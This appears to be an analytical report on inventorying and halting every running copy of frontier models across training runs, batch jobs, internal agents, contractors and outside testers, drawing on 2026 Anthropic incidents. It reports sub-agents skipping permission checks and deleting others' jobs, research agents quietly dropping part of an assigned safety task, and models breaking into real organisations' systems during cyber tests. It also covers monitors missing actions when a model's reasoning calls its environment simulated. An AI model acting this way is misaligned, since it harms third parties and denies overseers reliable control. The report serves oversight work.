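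Other engineers have since cut the time further. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports a reduction from 53 seconds to 7.2 for an 8-bit K2, using 32 eight-GPU servers for training and 32 for inference. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) reported 7.53 seconds for a 16-bit K2, which is twice the size, using 32 training servers and 16 inference servers. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two methods, but either can replace the model on more than a hundred chips in under eight seconds.

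These methods also bypass the disk, which matters more for an inventory. In LMSYS's comparison, saving the weights to disk and reloading them takes several minutes, during which both training and inference usually sit idle, so engineers have a strong incentive to save files only occasionally. Most versions of the model may exist in memory for a few minutes and never be saved as checkpoints. A register of storage locations, like the one in the EU's code of practice, would not list them.

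Fast reloading can also leave weights in ordinary memory, where a search of accelerator memory would miss them. LMSYS's method reserves 32 GB of ordinary memory per training chip to hold weights in the layout the inference engine uses. With 256 training chips, that comes to about 8 TB for a model of roughly 1 TB. These copies don't answer requests, but they matter if an order requires the developer to delete the weights as well as stop the model.

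### Which version, and when

The list needs a version and a time for each replica, because the weights change at every update and the name "K2" doesn't identify which ones a replica is running. For example, a run that updated its weights every 20 minutes for ten days would go through 720 versions. A correct statement at 14:10 that all replicas hold version 211 could be out of date by 14:25.

The serving software can supply the version. In LMSYS's procedure, each update pauses the inference engine, loads the weights, sets a new version label and resumes. The label shows only the current version, so the system also has to copy it into the record of each request.

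Some attempts take so long that they would hold up the whole round, so Moonshot pauses them and resumes them in the next round, after the weights have changed. One version of K2 may start a program that the next version finishes, so an entry for an attempt needs a range of versions. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek may also interrupt attempts when the weights change or when the scheduler needs the machines for other work. It also reports that a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

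Replicas in one run may have different weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains and generates at the same time on separate chips, so some attempts come from weights that the trainer has already replaced. Over twelve jobs, the system processed more than 80 million attempts, using up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference. At those maximums, a register that labelled every GPU "training" would mislabel 82 per cent of them.

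*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models that Moonshot did not make, recommends using stable identifiers to connect tasks, sessions, inference requests, rewards and training updates. These identifiers are meant to help engineers see how their system behaves, but they would also provide nearly all the information an inventory needs from a training run, with little extra work if engineers build them in from the start.

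### The growth in checkpoints

Engineers do save some versions, to recover from crashes and to compare stages of training. If they saved every tenth version in the ten-day example, they would have 72 files of about 2 TB each at 16 bits per parameter. They could load any of these months later and run it as a replica again. For example, Moonshot took an early checkpoint of K2 and trained it in three different ways to test whether rewriting the training texts helped. It then had to run all three derivative models to compare how well they answered factual questions.

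The problem is several times larger for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, draws on the company's technical report to explain that Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of effort, and then distilled all nine into the final model. If each of the nine runs had saved 72 checkpoints, there would have been 648 files before distillation began.

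The nine models also had to run again after their own training ended. During distillation, the final model writes an attempt, and its reward for each token depends on how probable that token is under whichever of the nine matches the task. Computing that probability requires loading the matching model. This copy generates no text, so a search for generated text would miss it, but it occupies chips and the final model's training depends on it.

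K3's training and evaluation created 51,219,741 sandboxes. This total is not a count of agents, because the system can copy a finished sandbox for a grader to work in. A count of the sandboxes active at one moment would also miss agents whose sandboxes are paused. According to codepointer, the software takes 133 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 49 to resume it, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. An agent in the middle of a task can therefore be stored entirely as a saved file and continue when the run does.

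Moonshot's harness for K3 can imitate several coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so that the model practices with different sets of tools and instructions. A log from such a run might look like a record of staff at work, and only its link to a training job would show that no staff were involved.

### Batch jobs that write and grade data

Developers also run models to produce training material without changing any weights at the time. For K2, Moonshot built a pipeline that produced examples of an agent using tools:

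1. It collected the specifications of more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and used models to generate over 20,000 more.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools, and generated tasks for each agent along with criteria for success.
3. One model played a user, the agent answered and called its tools, and a simulator returned plausible results. For some tasks, especially in programming, real sandboxes took the simulator's place.
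4. A judge model compared each transcript with the criteria, and Moonshot kept only those that passed.

The tool-use pipeline could generate tens of thousands of examples. Elsewhere in the same stage of training, Moonshot used K1.5, its earlier model, and several in-house specialist models to write candidate answers, which other models or people then graded. Moonshot doesn't name the model behind each role in the tool-use pipeline. An internal inventory would need to list each one, since a single batch job might run three or four models.

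The models run much more than the number of finished examples suggests. If one transcript in four passes the judge, a developer that wants 50,000 examples needs 200,000 transcripts. Suppose each transcript has ten turns, with one request per turn to each of the user model, the agent and the simulator, plus one request to the judge at the end. That makes 6.2 million requests, or 3.1 billion tokens of output at 500 tokens per request. One of DeepSeek's decoding units, at its average speed, could generate that much in a little over three hours. The real job would take longer because each turn has to wait for the one before it, but it could still start after an inventory on Friday and finish well before the next one on Monday.

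A batch job leaves a queue entry with the time, the account and usually the command that started it, and a scheduler record of the chips it used. It also leaves output files with dates and an owner, which may last for years. These records are better than what remains of many chat sessions, and they make batch jobs fairly easy to find if the scheduler started them.

The job's records may still not name a person. Pipelines often run under a team's account, and the end of one job can trigger the next, so the last human decision may have been weeks earlier. Staff have no live session to observe and no user to ask. The command may identify the model only by a folder whose contents have since changed. The files may also be incomplete. In this example, a team that keeps only the successful transcripts discards three-quarters of the evidence. Staff can partly make up for this by comparing the files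 with the chip time. If the chips could have generated four times as much text as the files contain, the difference may come from discarded attempts or from a second, unrecorded task in the same job.

Grading jobs leave even less behind. To choose problems of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning, Moonshot ran an earlier version of K2 on them repeatedly and measured how often it succeeded. The useful output is one success rate per problem. A developer could keep the rates, delete the answers and have almost no evidence that a frontier model had produced the rates.

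### Whether stopping "use" includes these runs

Someone who receives an order to stop using a model has to decide whether it covers training runs and batch jobs. On the narrowest reading, a model is in use only when a person or product sends it a request, so staff need to list only the endpoints and their callers, which is a short list. But the reinforcement-learning run then continues after the company has officially stopped using the model, and by the next day it has produced dozens of new versions.

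A wider reading counts every process in which the weights produce or judge text. The list then includes replicas inside training runs, critics and judge models, models that supply probabilities for distillation, and all batch jobs. It must also include paused attempts, which use no chips at the time of the order but would resume with the run.

An even broader reading of an order could cover training in which the model generates nothing, such as fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts. OpenAI's halt in July 2026 covered training on derivative models as well as running copies. Staff following this reading would need the full record of which model came from which. K2 itself would be a difficult case because it learned partly from answers that K1.5 had written, so an order against "K1.5 and its derivatives" might arguably cover it.

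The order's purpose should decide which reading applies. If the concern is what a model might do with tools, the wider reading is clearly right, since a replica in a training run may be executing code in thousands of sandboxes, while a chat window only returns text. An order about who may use a model, like the US restriction on foreign nationals in June 2026, is hard to apply to batch jobs, because a job run under a team account has no obvious user, and the people who matter may be those who can open its output files.

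The main argument for leaving training runs out of a halt is the cost of idling thousands of expensive chips. That cost is real, but the systems described here already pause at every update and can save unfinished attempts, so a halt between rounds need not destroy much work.

Replicas in a training run, like those in a serving cluster, may restart if staff shut them down one at a time. Moonshot designed its inference replicas to restart independently. According to *checkpoint engine*, a copy of the software's documentation, one of the software's two modes is for supplying weights to replicas that join late, for example after a restart. Staff therefore need to cancel the job that controls the replicas and check that the scheduler doesn't put it back in the queue.

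The output files remain no matter which reading the developer adopts. A team could train a new model on K1.5's saved answers long after the last copy of K1.5 had shut down, and a search for running copies would not detect this.

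## Anthropic's internal agents: an unlogged employee session and its sub-agents

Replicas in training runs and batch jobs hold chips under a job number, so they can be found through the scheduler. Coding agents usually hold no chips, so a list of them has to come from the software that starts them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers the company's 17 September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

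The figure of over 30,000 agents isn't a total for the company. The Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, presents it as the number of agents at the company and doesn't mention the platform. It excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and agents with jobs outside research and engineering. An agent that an employee starts by hand on a research cluster may not belong to any platform. The press accounts also don't define "agent", so the figure may or may not include sub-agents, which could change the total severalfold.

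The figure also doesn't show how many replicas the agents need. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If 30,000 agents ran all month and made all of those decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds, so a count of requests in progress at the replicas would probably be well below 30,000.

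### How one agent starts another

A coding agent starts a sub-agent much as it opens a file, by calling a tool that the harness provides. The model writes a task for the sub-agent, such as finding every test that depends on a certain function. The harness then begins a second cycle of calls and actions in a new conversation, which opens with that task and usually leaves out most of what the parent has read. When the sub-agent finishes or gives up, the harness returns its closing summary to the parent as the result of the tool call. Engineers like this because several sub-agents can work at once and the parent's conversation stays short.

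Where sub-agents run matters for listing them. A sub-agent inside the parent's program stops when that program stops, and one set of transcripts may cover both. But an agent that can run commands may start a separate copy of the agent program, or submit a job that starts one on another machine. Those copies can keep running after the parent has finished. They work from instructions given by the parent or stored in its files, and the files may be months old.

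A parent-child record connects each sub-agent to the agent that started it. For a search, each entry needs at least the following:

| Item in the entry | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own identifier | To tell it apart from others that use the same credential |
| Its parent's identifier | To follow the tree up or down |
| The identifier of the first session | To find the whole tree if an entry in the middle is missing |
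| A responsible person or team | To have somebody to ask |
| Checkpoint and harness | To apply an order that covers only one model |
| Machine or job | To stop the agent |
| Permissions | To judge what it could have changed |
| Start and end times | To work out whether it was running at a stated moment |
| Location of the transcript | To learn what it did |

The person responsible for an agent can be hard to name. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked inside the company both with and without human operators. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes agents, such as those that sort tickets or review code, that run under a system service account, which has a single purpose and isn't tied to a human. For these agents, the entry should name the team that deployed the agent. If several colleagues share one agent, the entry should also name the colleague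 who requested the task.

If the parent writes a sub-agent's log entry after the sub-agent has started, a crash between the two events leaves a running agent with no entry. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, recommends that the launching software write the entry before it starts the agent, in a log that allows additions but no changes. It also recommends that an independent service issue a receipt for each task, so that staff can later compare the receipts with the work produced and investigate any gaps.

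### Trees and turnover

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent starts five sub-agents, each of these starts five more, and each of those starts another five. The tree then contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents,

all from one typed instruction. Four-fifths of them are at the lowest level, three steps away from the session that the person opened. One more level would bring the total to 781.

The effect of a missing entry depends on the agent's place in the tree. If the entry is for an agent at the lowest level, staff lose track of that agent alone. If it is for one of the first five, they also lose the link to the 30 agents below it, unless every entry includes the identifier of the first session. Adding that identifier to every entry takes almost no extra resources.

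As with replicas, stopping the agents one at a time may not work, because a parent whose task has failed can start a replacement. It is safer to block new starts throughout the tree before stopping the remaining agents.

Thirty thousand agents could be about 192 trees of this size or 30,000 separate sessions. Before a shutdown, staff might therefore have to contact more than a hundred times as many people in the second case as in the first, and they could tell which case applied only from the parent-child records.

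Agents also come and go quickly. When the number running stays steady, it equals the number that start each minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one runs. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 30,000 agents run at once for 20 minutes on average. Then

30,000 ÷ 20 = 1,500

agents start every minute, and as many finish.

At that rate, an hourly list is out of date long before the next one is made. If every agent ran for exactly 20 minutes, all those on a 14:00 list would have finished by 14:20. Another 90,000 would start before 15:00, and 60,000 of them would finish before then and appear on neither list. Even during a five-minute query, 7,500 new agents would start.

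Anthropic's other figures don't suggest that the example is exaggerated. The company's offline monitor examines agents' activity after it has happened. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today that it flags one or two in every thousand. Together, these imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, whereas 1,500 starts a minute would come to about 15 million starts a week. The totals may differ because one agent may produce several transcripts and the monitor may cover more than one platform. Still, any list of agents at Anthropic has to handle tens of millions of transcripts a week.

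A continuous record handles this much better than repeated counts. The launching software writes one entry when an agent starts and another when it finishes, so staff can work out which agents were running at any past or present moment. At one kilobyte per entry, the example would produce about 4.3 GB a day, a trivial amount for a company of this kind. The difficult part is making sure that every way of starting an agent produces an entry.

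### The deleted jobs

At least one way of starting agents at Anthropic left them outside the company's monitoring. The case appears in section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, reports that one employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by Anthropic's automated offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs.

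Anthropic found out because of the deletions. Staff then shut the agent down, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the sub-agent had not disturbed anyone else's work, the company might never have learned that it had run.

Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. A transcript might well have settled the question, because coding agents often write out a plan before they act, and the transcript includes the commands they run and the results. An investigator could have looked for the point where the sub-agent mistook other people's jobs for its own. Staff may have known exactly what they had lost, because a scheduler normally records which account cancelled which job and when, but that record doesn't include the reason for the cancellation.

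Without transcripts, it would also be hard to establish what the other sub-agents had done. Deleted jobs are obvious, but people might not notice if an agent only read files or changed a line in a shared program. Even counting the sub-agents would require other evidence, such as the cluster's records of running programs.

A hardware search that can find forgotten replicas would probably have missed these agents. The simplest explanation is that they used replicas Anthropic already knew about, so every chip behind those replicas would have had an approved job. The lists of checkpoints and replicas could have been perfect even though the lists of callers and agents were incomplete.

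Whether this was shadow use depends on whether Anthropic's rules required the employee's sessions to be logged. An audit against those rules would catch a session left unlogged by oversight, but not one that was deliberately exempted, so the remedy depends on which it was.

An unlisted agent can do more harm as Anthropic gives its agents more access. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

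Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks, according to ai.rud.is. These controls should make a similar accident less likely, but blocking dangerous actions doesn't add unlogged sessions to a list of running copies. In the August report, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on the most sensitive clusters and said it was working on this.

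### Unread records and missing ones

Anthropic monitored most staff's internal use of its models, but how much it reviewed depended on the kind of traffic. One automated monitor checked only the models' output. It covered every completion from the most common agent tools that included extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a sample of other tool-using work. Another monitor checked prompts as well as output. It covered a substantial sample of consequential actions in the most common coding tools, but only a small fraction of a percent of other internal traffic. Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from offline monitoring, though it logged most of that traffic.

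Automated filters then reduced the results to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. In the September figures, people also review about 50 cases a week, or one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the offline monitor flags. Other models therefore do nearly all of the reviewing. Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in this system and withheld the details from the public version of the report to keep them out of search results and training data. A staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the system for three weeks in February and March and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

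A review rate of well under one per cent sounds like almost no review, and for a single harmful act it nearly is. Sampling works much better against behaviour that recurs. If a monitor reads a randomly chosen fraction p of all exchanges, and an agent misbehaves in n of them, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent for 100 such exchanges and 95 per cent for 300. The actual chance of detection is lower, because the monitor must also recognise the misbehaviour when reading it.

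Anthropic relies on this kind of reasoning in its August report. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises it, a model that took harmful actions would probably try several times, many attempts would occur in monitored traffic, and Anthropic would detect at least one and then be likely to prevent the harm. This is reasonable for traffic that the monitors sample only lightly, but it fails for a session that no monitor covers, because p is then zero and so is the chance of detection, however many times the agent tries.

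Sessions also tend to go missing in groups. The formula assumes that each exchange has an independent chance of review, but in the deleted jobs the sub-agents went unmonitored along with their parent. If all the agents in a 156-agent tree inherit the same gap, repeated attempts within the tree don't raise the odds of detection.

Staff can still go back to a record that nobody read at the time. This proved useful in another incident in the August report, which *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes in detail. For safety research, Anthropic had set several Claude agents to look for training data that appears harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings about the task and decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the existing ones. It wrote this decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Later agents did the same. The automated scores stayed normal,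 and three days passed before someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook.

The review plainly failed, since the change went unnoticed for three days. But once somebody looked, staff could read the agents' reason in a notebook and see that it had spread from one agent to others. The people who investigated the deleted jobs had no such record.

Storing transcripts also lets a developer review more of them later, which it cannot do for a session that left none. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, looking for test environments that had failed to contain a model. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

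An inventory requires even less information than a transcript. Staff can count, find and stop an agent that nobody has reviewed, as long as it has an entry.

Uneven coverage already influences where Anthropic runs its models. In July its most capable model was an internal one it calls Model 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic planned to run Model 2 first in places with better controls, then more widely inside the company. Such a rollout works only if staff know which agents call which model.

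### The changes of August 2026

On 31 August, in a post prompted mainly by incidents in outside cybersecurity tests, Anthropic announced two changes relevant to unlisted agents. It had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving frontier models. It was also building controls on internal inference to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the post described.

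Wider offline monitoring should reduce the number of sessions that nobody could examine later. But "most" excludes some uses, and Anthropic did not say how many or which ones. The word "frontier" may also exclude older and smaller models, which an inventory would still have to list.

The controls on inference could help an inventory more, depending on how Anthropic builds them. Every agent has to send requests to a model, no matter who started the agent or where its program runs. If an endpoint refused all requests without a registered session identifier, an unlisted agent would get only error messages, and the employee would notice within seconds a mistake that now goes unseen. Anthropic has not described its controls in this detail, and on 31 August it was still building them. A check at the endpoint would also miss jobs that load their own copy of the weights.

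Some of the company's earlier security work may also help. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls and monitoring. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, required internal services to verify one another's identity, retired old infrastructure configurations, and expanded what it records on individual machines. Verified identities make the list of callers more reliable, and records from the machine can show that an agent program is running even if the program keeps no log. But the deletions happened in the period up to 15 July, so some of this work may already have been in place.

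In its September post, Anthropic reported that an online monitor checked every action by the agents on its most-used platform before execution. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in August. Checking every action beforehand is a much stronger safeguard than reviewing a sample afterwards. But these figures cover only one platform, and an agent started elsewhere would not affect them, so they don't show whether Anthropic has covered the remaining employees and sensitive clusters.

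Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI systems to analyse them. thezvi judges that Anthropic has made only marginal progress on this and the policy's related security goals.

Anthropic could measure the remaining gap by comparing the number of tokens its replicas generate for internal agents with the number in those agents' logged transcripts, which it records separately. As a hypothetical example, if the replicas generated 500 billion tokens in a week and the transcripts contained 480 billion, the other 20 billion, or 4 per cent, would belong to sessions without transcripts. Anthropic could start tracing those sessions from the credentials on their requests. Both totals are ordinary operating data, and comparing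 them wouldn't require anyone to read a conversation.

Staff could also test the list by starting harmless agents on each platform and cluster, having some of them start sub-agents, and checking that all of them appear under the right parent. If any were missing, staff would learn of the gap before a real unlisted agent did damage. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends a similar test for monitoring systems, in which staff periodically feed in known violations to confirm that the system still raises an alert.

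Outsiders may eventually be able to check the result. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees'. To check the result, the evaluators would need machine and inference records as well as the agents' transcripts, because transcripts alone can't show which sessions are missing.

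## Contractors and outside testers: use beyond the developer's own systems

Contractors and outside testers call a developer's models from computers that the developer doesn't manage, often through software that someone else built. The copies they use usually still run on the developer's accelerators, so a search of that hardware will find them. But the search doesn't show who is sending the requests or what the model can access on the caller's side. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had wrong information about both.

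### Contractors treated as internal users

Developers pay people to talk with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. At Anthropic, many of these people work for outside vendors and reach Claude through what the company calls its human feedback platforms.

Anthropic also has classifiers, programs that check exchanges as they happen and block any that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers the company's August risk report. In those eleven months, roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended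 conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag, a setting carried by the requests, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off the blocking. According to ai.rud.is, it also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so nothing reached a reviewer. That record would have shown no alerts from the platforms, as if all 133 million exchanges had been harmless. A count of the exchanges the classifiers had checked would have exposed the problem much sooner, because it would have shown zero for platforms that handled about 400,000 exchanges on an average day.

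The label "internal" fit the work, which Anthropic had commissioned for its own models, but it didn't fit the people doing it, who worked for vendors and had been vetted only by them. Anthropic now acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave). A list of callers therefore needs separate entries for the purpose of the work, the caller's employer and the safeguards that apply, because if one label covers all three, a mistake about the employer can switch off a safeguard.

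Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap. Anthropic closed it the same month an outsider told the company about a different problem on the same platforms, but neither account connects the two events.

### What the saved transcripts made possible

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could do much of the missing review afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that a person had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

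This is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the harmful messages, since staff read fewer than a hundred transcripts themselves. Anthropic could not have run the same check on the unlogged employee's agents, because they left no transcripts.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the reasoning, a model would meaningfully help with a biological weapon only through repeated exchanges over weeks. The blogger thezvi disagrees, arguing that someone may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single conversation could help a great deal.

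Even on Anthropic's assumption, the length of each conversation is weak evidence, because a contractor could hold forty short conversations in a month, none of them alarming when read alone. To rule that out, staff would have to read each person's transcripts together, which requires accounts that identify individuals. The transcripts would be grouped wrongly if several people at a vendor shared a login, or if one person worked for two vendors.

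Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open, and the report did not cover this traffic. Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Even a correct assessment of every listed surface could have led to the wrong rating, because the platforms weren't on the list. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

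The company also concludes from the discovery that it is more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and adds that Anthropic's mistakes often last a long time and occur on a very large scale. Both points suggest that staff should search for other requests with the same internal-use flag and check who is sending them. That search needs only the request records, and it would have worked at any time in the eleven months.

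### The key that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic learned of the other problem in April 2026, when somebody outside the company alerted it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found a handful of vendors' data labellers had exploited a software weakness to obtain an API key, a credential for calling models. The key let them use models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which ran for them without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

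The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Once Anthropic learned of the access, it contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody obtained model weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

The quick 90-minute response suggests that Anthropic could trace the key to an endpoint and shut it off without a long search. But the whole delay was about two weeks, and nearly all of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to stop. The company found out only because somebody told it.

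The developer's own list of callers would probably not have revealed the problem. A request that reaches the gateway with a valid key issued for a vendor's platform shows no obvious sign of being unusual. The platform's records, however, should show which tasks it has assigned and to whom. Suppose those records account for 200,000 requests in a week, but the gateway has logged 206,000 under the platform's key. Staff would need to explain the other 6,000, and could look first at any that named a model the contractors were not assigned to use. This comparison would work only if the platform's task records were independent of the gateway's log.

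According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the access for biological weapons and says he would worry most about distillation. Revoking the key ended the contractors' use of Mythos Preview but would not have retrieved any answers they had saved. A model trained on those answers would be a derivative running on someone else's computers, and Anthropic would have no record of it.

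### What the number 141,006 counts

Outside testers create a different difficulty. Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computer systems, and some tests run in environments built by partners. One partner, the security firm Irregular, supplied exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden text. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but some of the environments were online.

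Anthropic began checking its old test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. They notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July.

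According to that account, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic describes them as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", so the figure counts the runs it searched, not those that had a working connection or used one. thezvi instead takes the figure to mean that a model had open access to the internet 141,006 times. The three incidents involved six of the runs, or about one in 23,500.

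Four of the six runs repeated one exercise, and all four reached the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from this company in the most serious of the three cases. The other two organisations were a security company, reached by Mythos 5, and the owner of an internet-facing application, reached by an internal research model. Counting by model, run or organisation gives different totals, so an inventory of test runs needs an identifier for each run as well as for the exercise and the checkpoint.

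The earliest of these incidents took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the machines had internet access until the July review. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the activity, and was still trying to contact the third.

A search for unexplained copies would not have helped, because the tests were authorised and Anthropic had recorded them. Each run's entry could have listed the correct model, partner and date even if the environment's internet access was misconfigured. Staff would have had to check that access separately, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test began.

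### Why nobody read the transcripts earlier

Anthropic held the transcripts that revealed the incidents, so the three-month delay was a failure of review. In its 31 August post, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

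According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitor read only 0.2 per cent of the traffic in which all the cyber incidents occurred. Tests that Anthropic (2026) reported in September show that a model's written reasoning could also keep the monitor from raising an alert. When the company ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the company removed that reasoning.

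These two rates multiply. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, and the monitor samples each of them independently. The chance of at least one alert is

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

if the monitor reads the model's reasoning, and

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

if it doesn't. The figures are only a rough guide, since Anthropic may have used a different monitor in the spring and real actions are not independent. But they do suggest that reading more of the traffic would have been an inefficient remedy while the monitor kept accepting the model's own account of where it was.

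### The incident missing from the first review

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, the oldest of the four. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January 2026, during another exercise built by the same partner. Anthropic discovered the incident about seven months later.

The first review missed the January run because it did not cover the relevant transcripts. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a lot of material, so it used what it calls an agentic search, in which a model selects where to look instead of working through a complete list. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR's upcoming investigation of the incidents, and they found the January run when they scanned it.

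Anthropic would not have found the fourth incident by reading the 141,006 runs more carefully, because the incident was not among them. In July the company had no independent list of test runs to check its search against. A simple list could have recorded each run's partner, exercise, checkpoint, date and transcript location. Staff could then have noticed that a group of runs from January was missing from the search results. Assembling files for someone else served as a crude version of the same check.

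Anthropic then searched far more widely, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with reinforcement-learning environments, sub-agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

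Finding all four again is a useful test of the method, but four cases are too few to establish how many others it would miss. If a scan catches each incident with a probability of three-quarters, it will still find all four about 32 per cent of the time:

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

Anthropic also knew what those four incidents looked like when it ran the scan, so the result is better evidence against further incidents of the same kind than against unfamiliar ones.

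The size of the scan alone also can't show that nothing relevant was left out. Anthropic's September figures imply that its internal agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the 481 million scanned would be only about five to ten weeks' worth at that rate. The scan drew on different material, though, which Anthropic chose with the risk in mind. The share of each team's runs that the scan covered would be more informative.

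### Hosting the model without seeing the harness

In the tests with Irregular, Anthropic had transcripts because it wrote the prompts and took part in running the evaluations. When other testers build the whole harness themselves, the developer hosts the replica but may know only what passes through the endpoint about the program that calls it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one security challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026, using several models, including Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the models internet access. Ten of the runs produced unsanctioned actions against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. AISI reported them on 4 August. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts, and in September it was still planning its own assessment of them.

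AISI had the environment, the logs and people looking at the results, so it recognised within days what Anthropic had taken months to find in Irregular's exercises. The case also shows that a developer may know little about how its model is used elsewhere. Anthropic could presumably have told from its endpoint that AISI was sending requests to Mythos 5, but it would have had to ask AISI how many runs those requests represented, which tools the model had and what happened on the other machines.

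The developer can estimate the number of outside runs from the requests it receives, without help from the contractor or tester. The calling program usually resends the whole conversation at every turn, so requests from one conversation share the same opening text. If the developer keeps that text, or a short code calculated from it, it can group the requests and count the conversations. The count will be higher than the number of runs if the harness starts sub-agents, since each has its own conversation, and it may be too low if many runs open with identical instructions.

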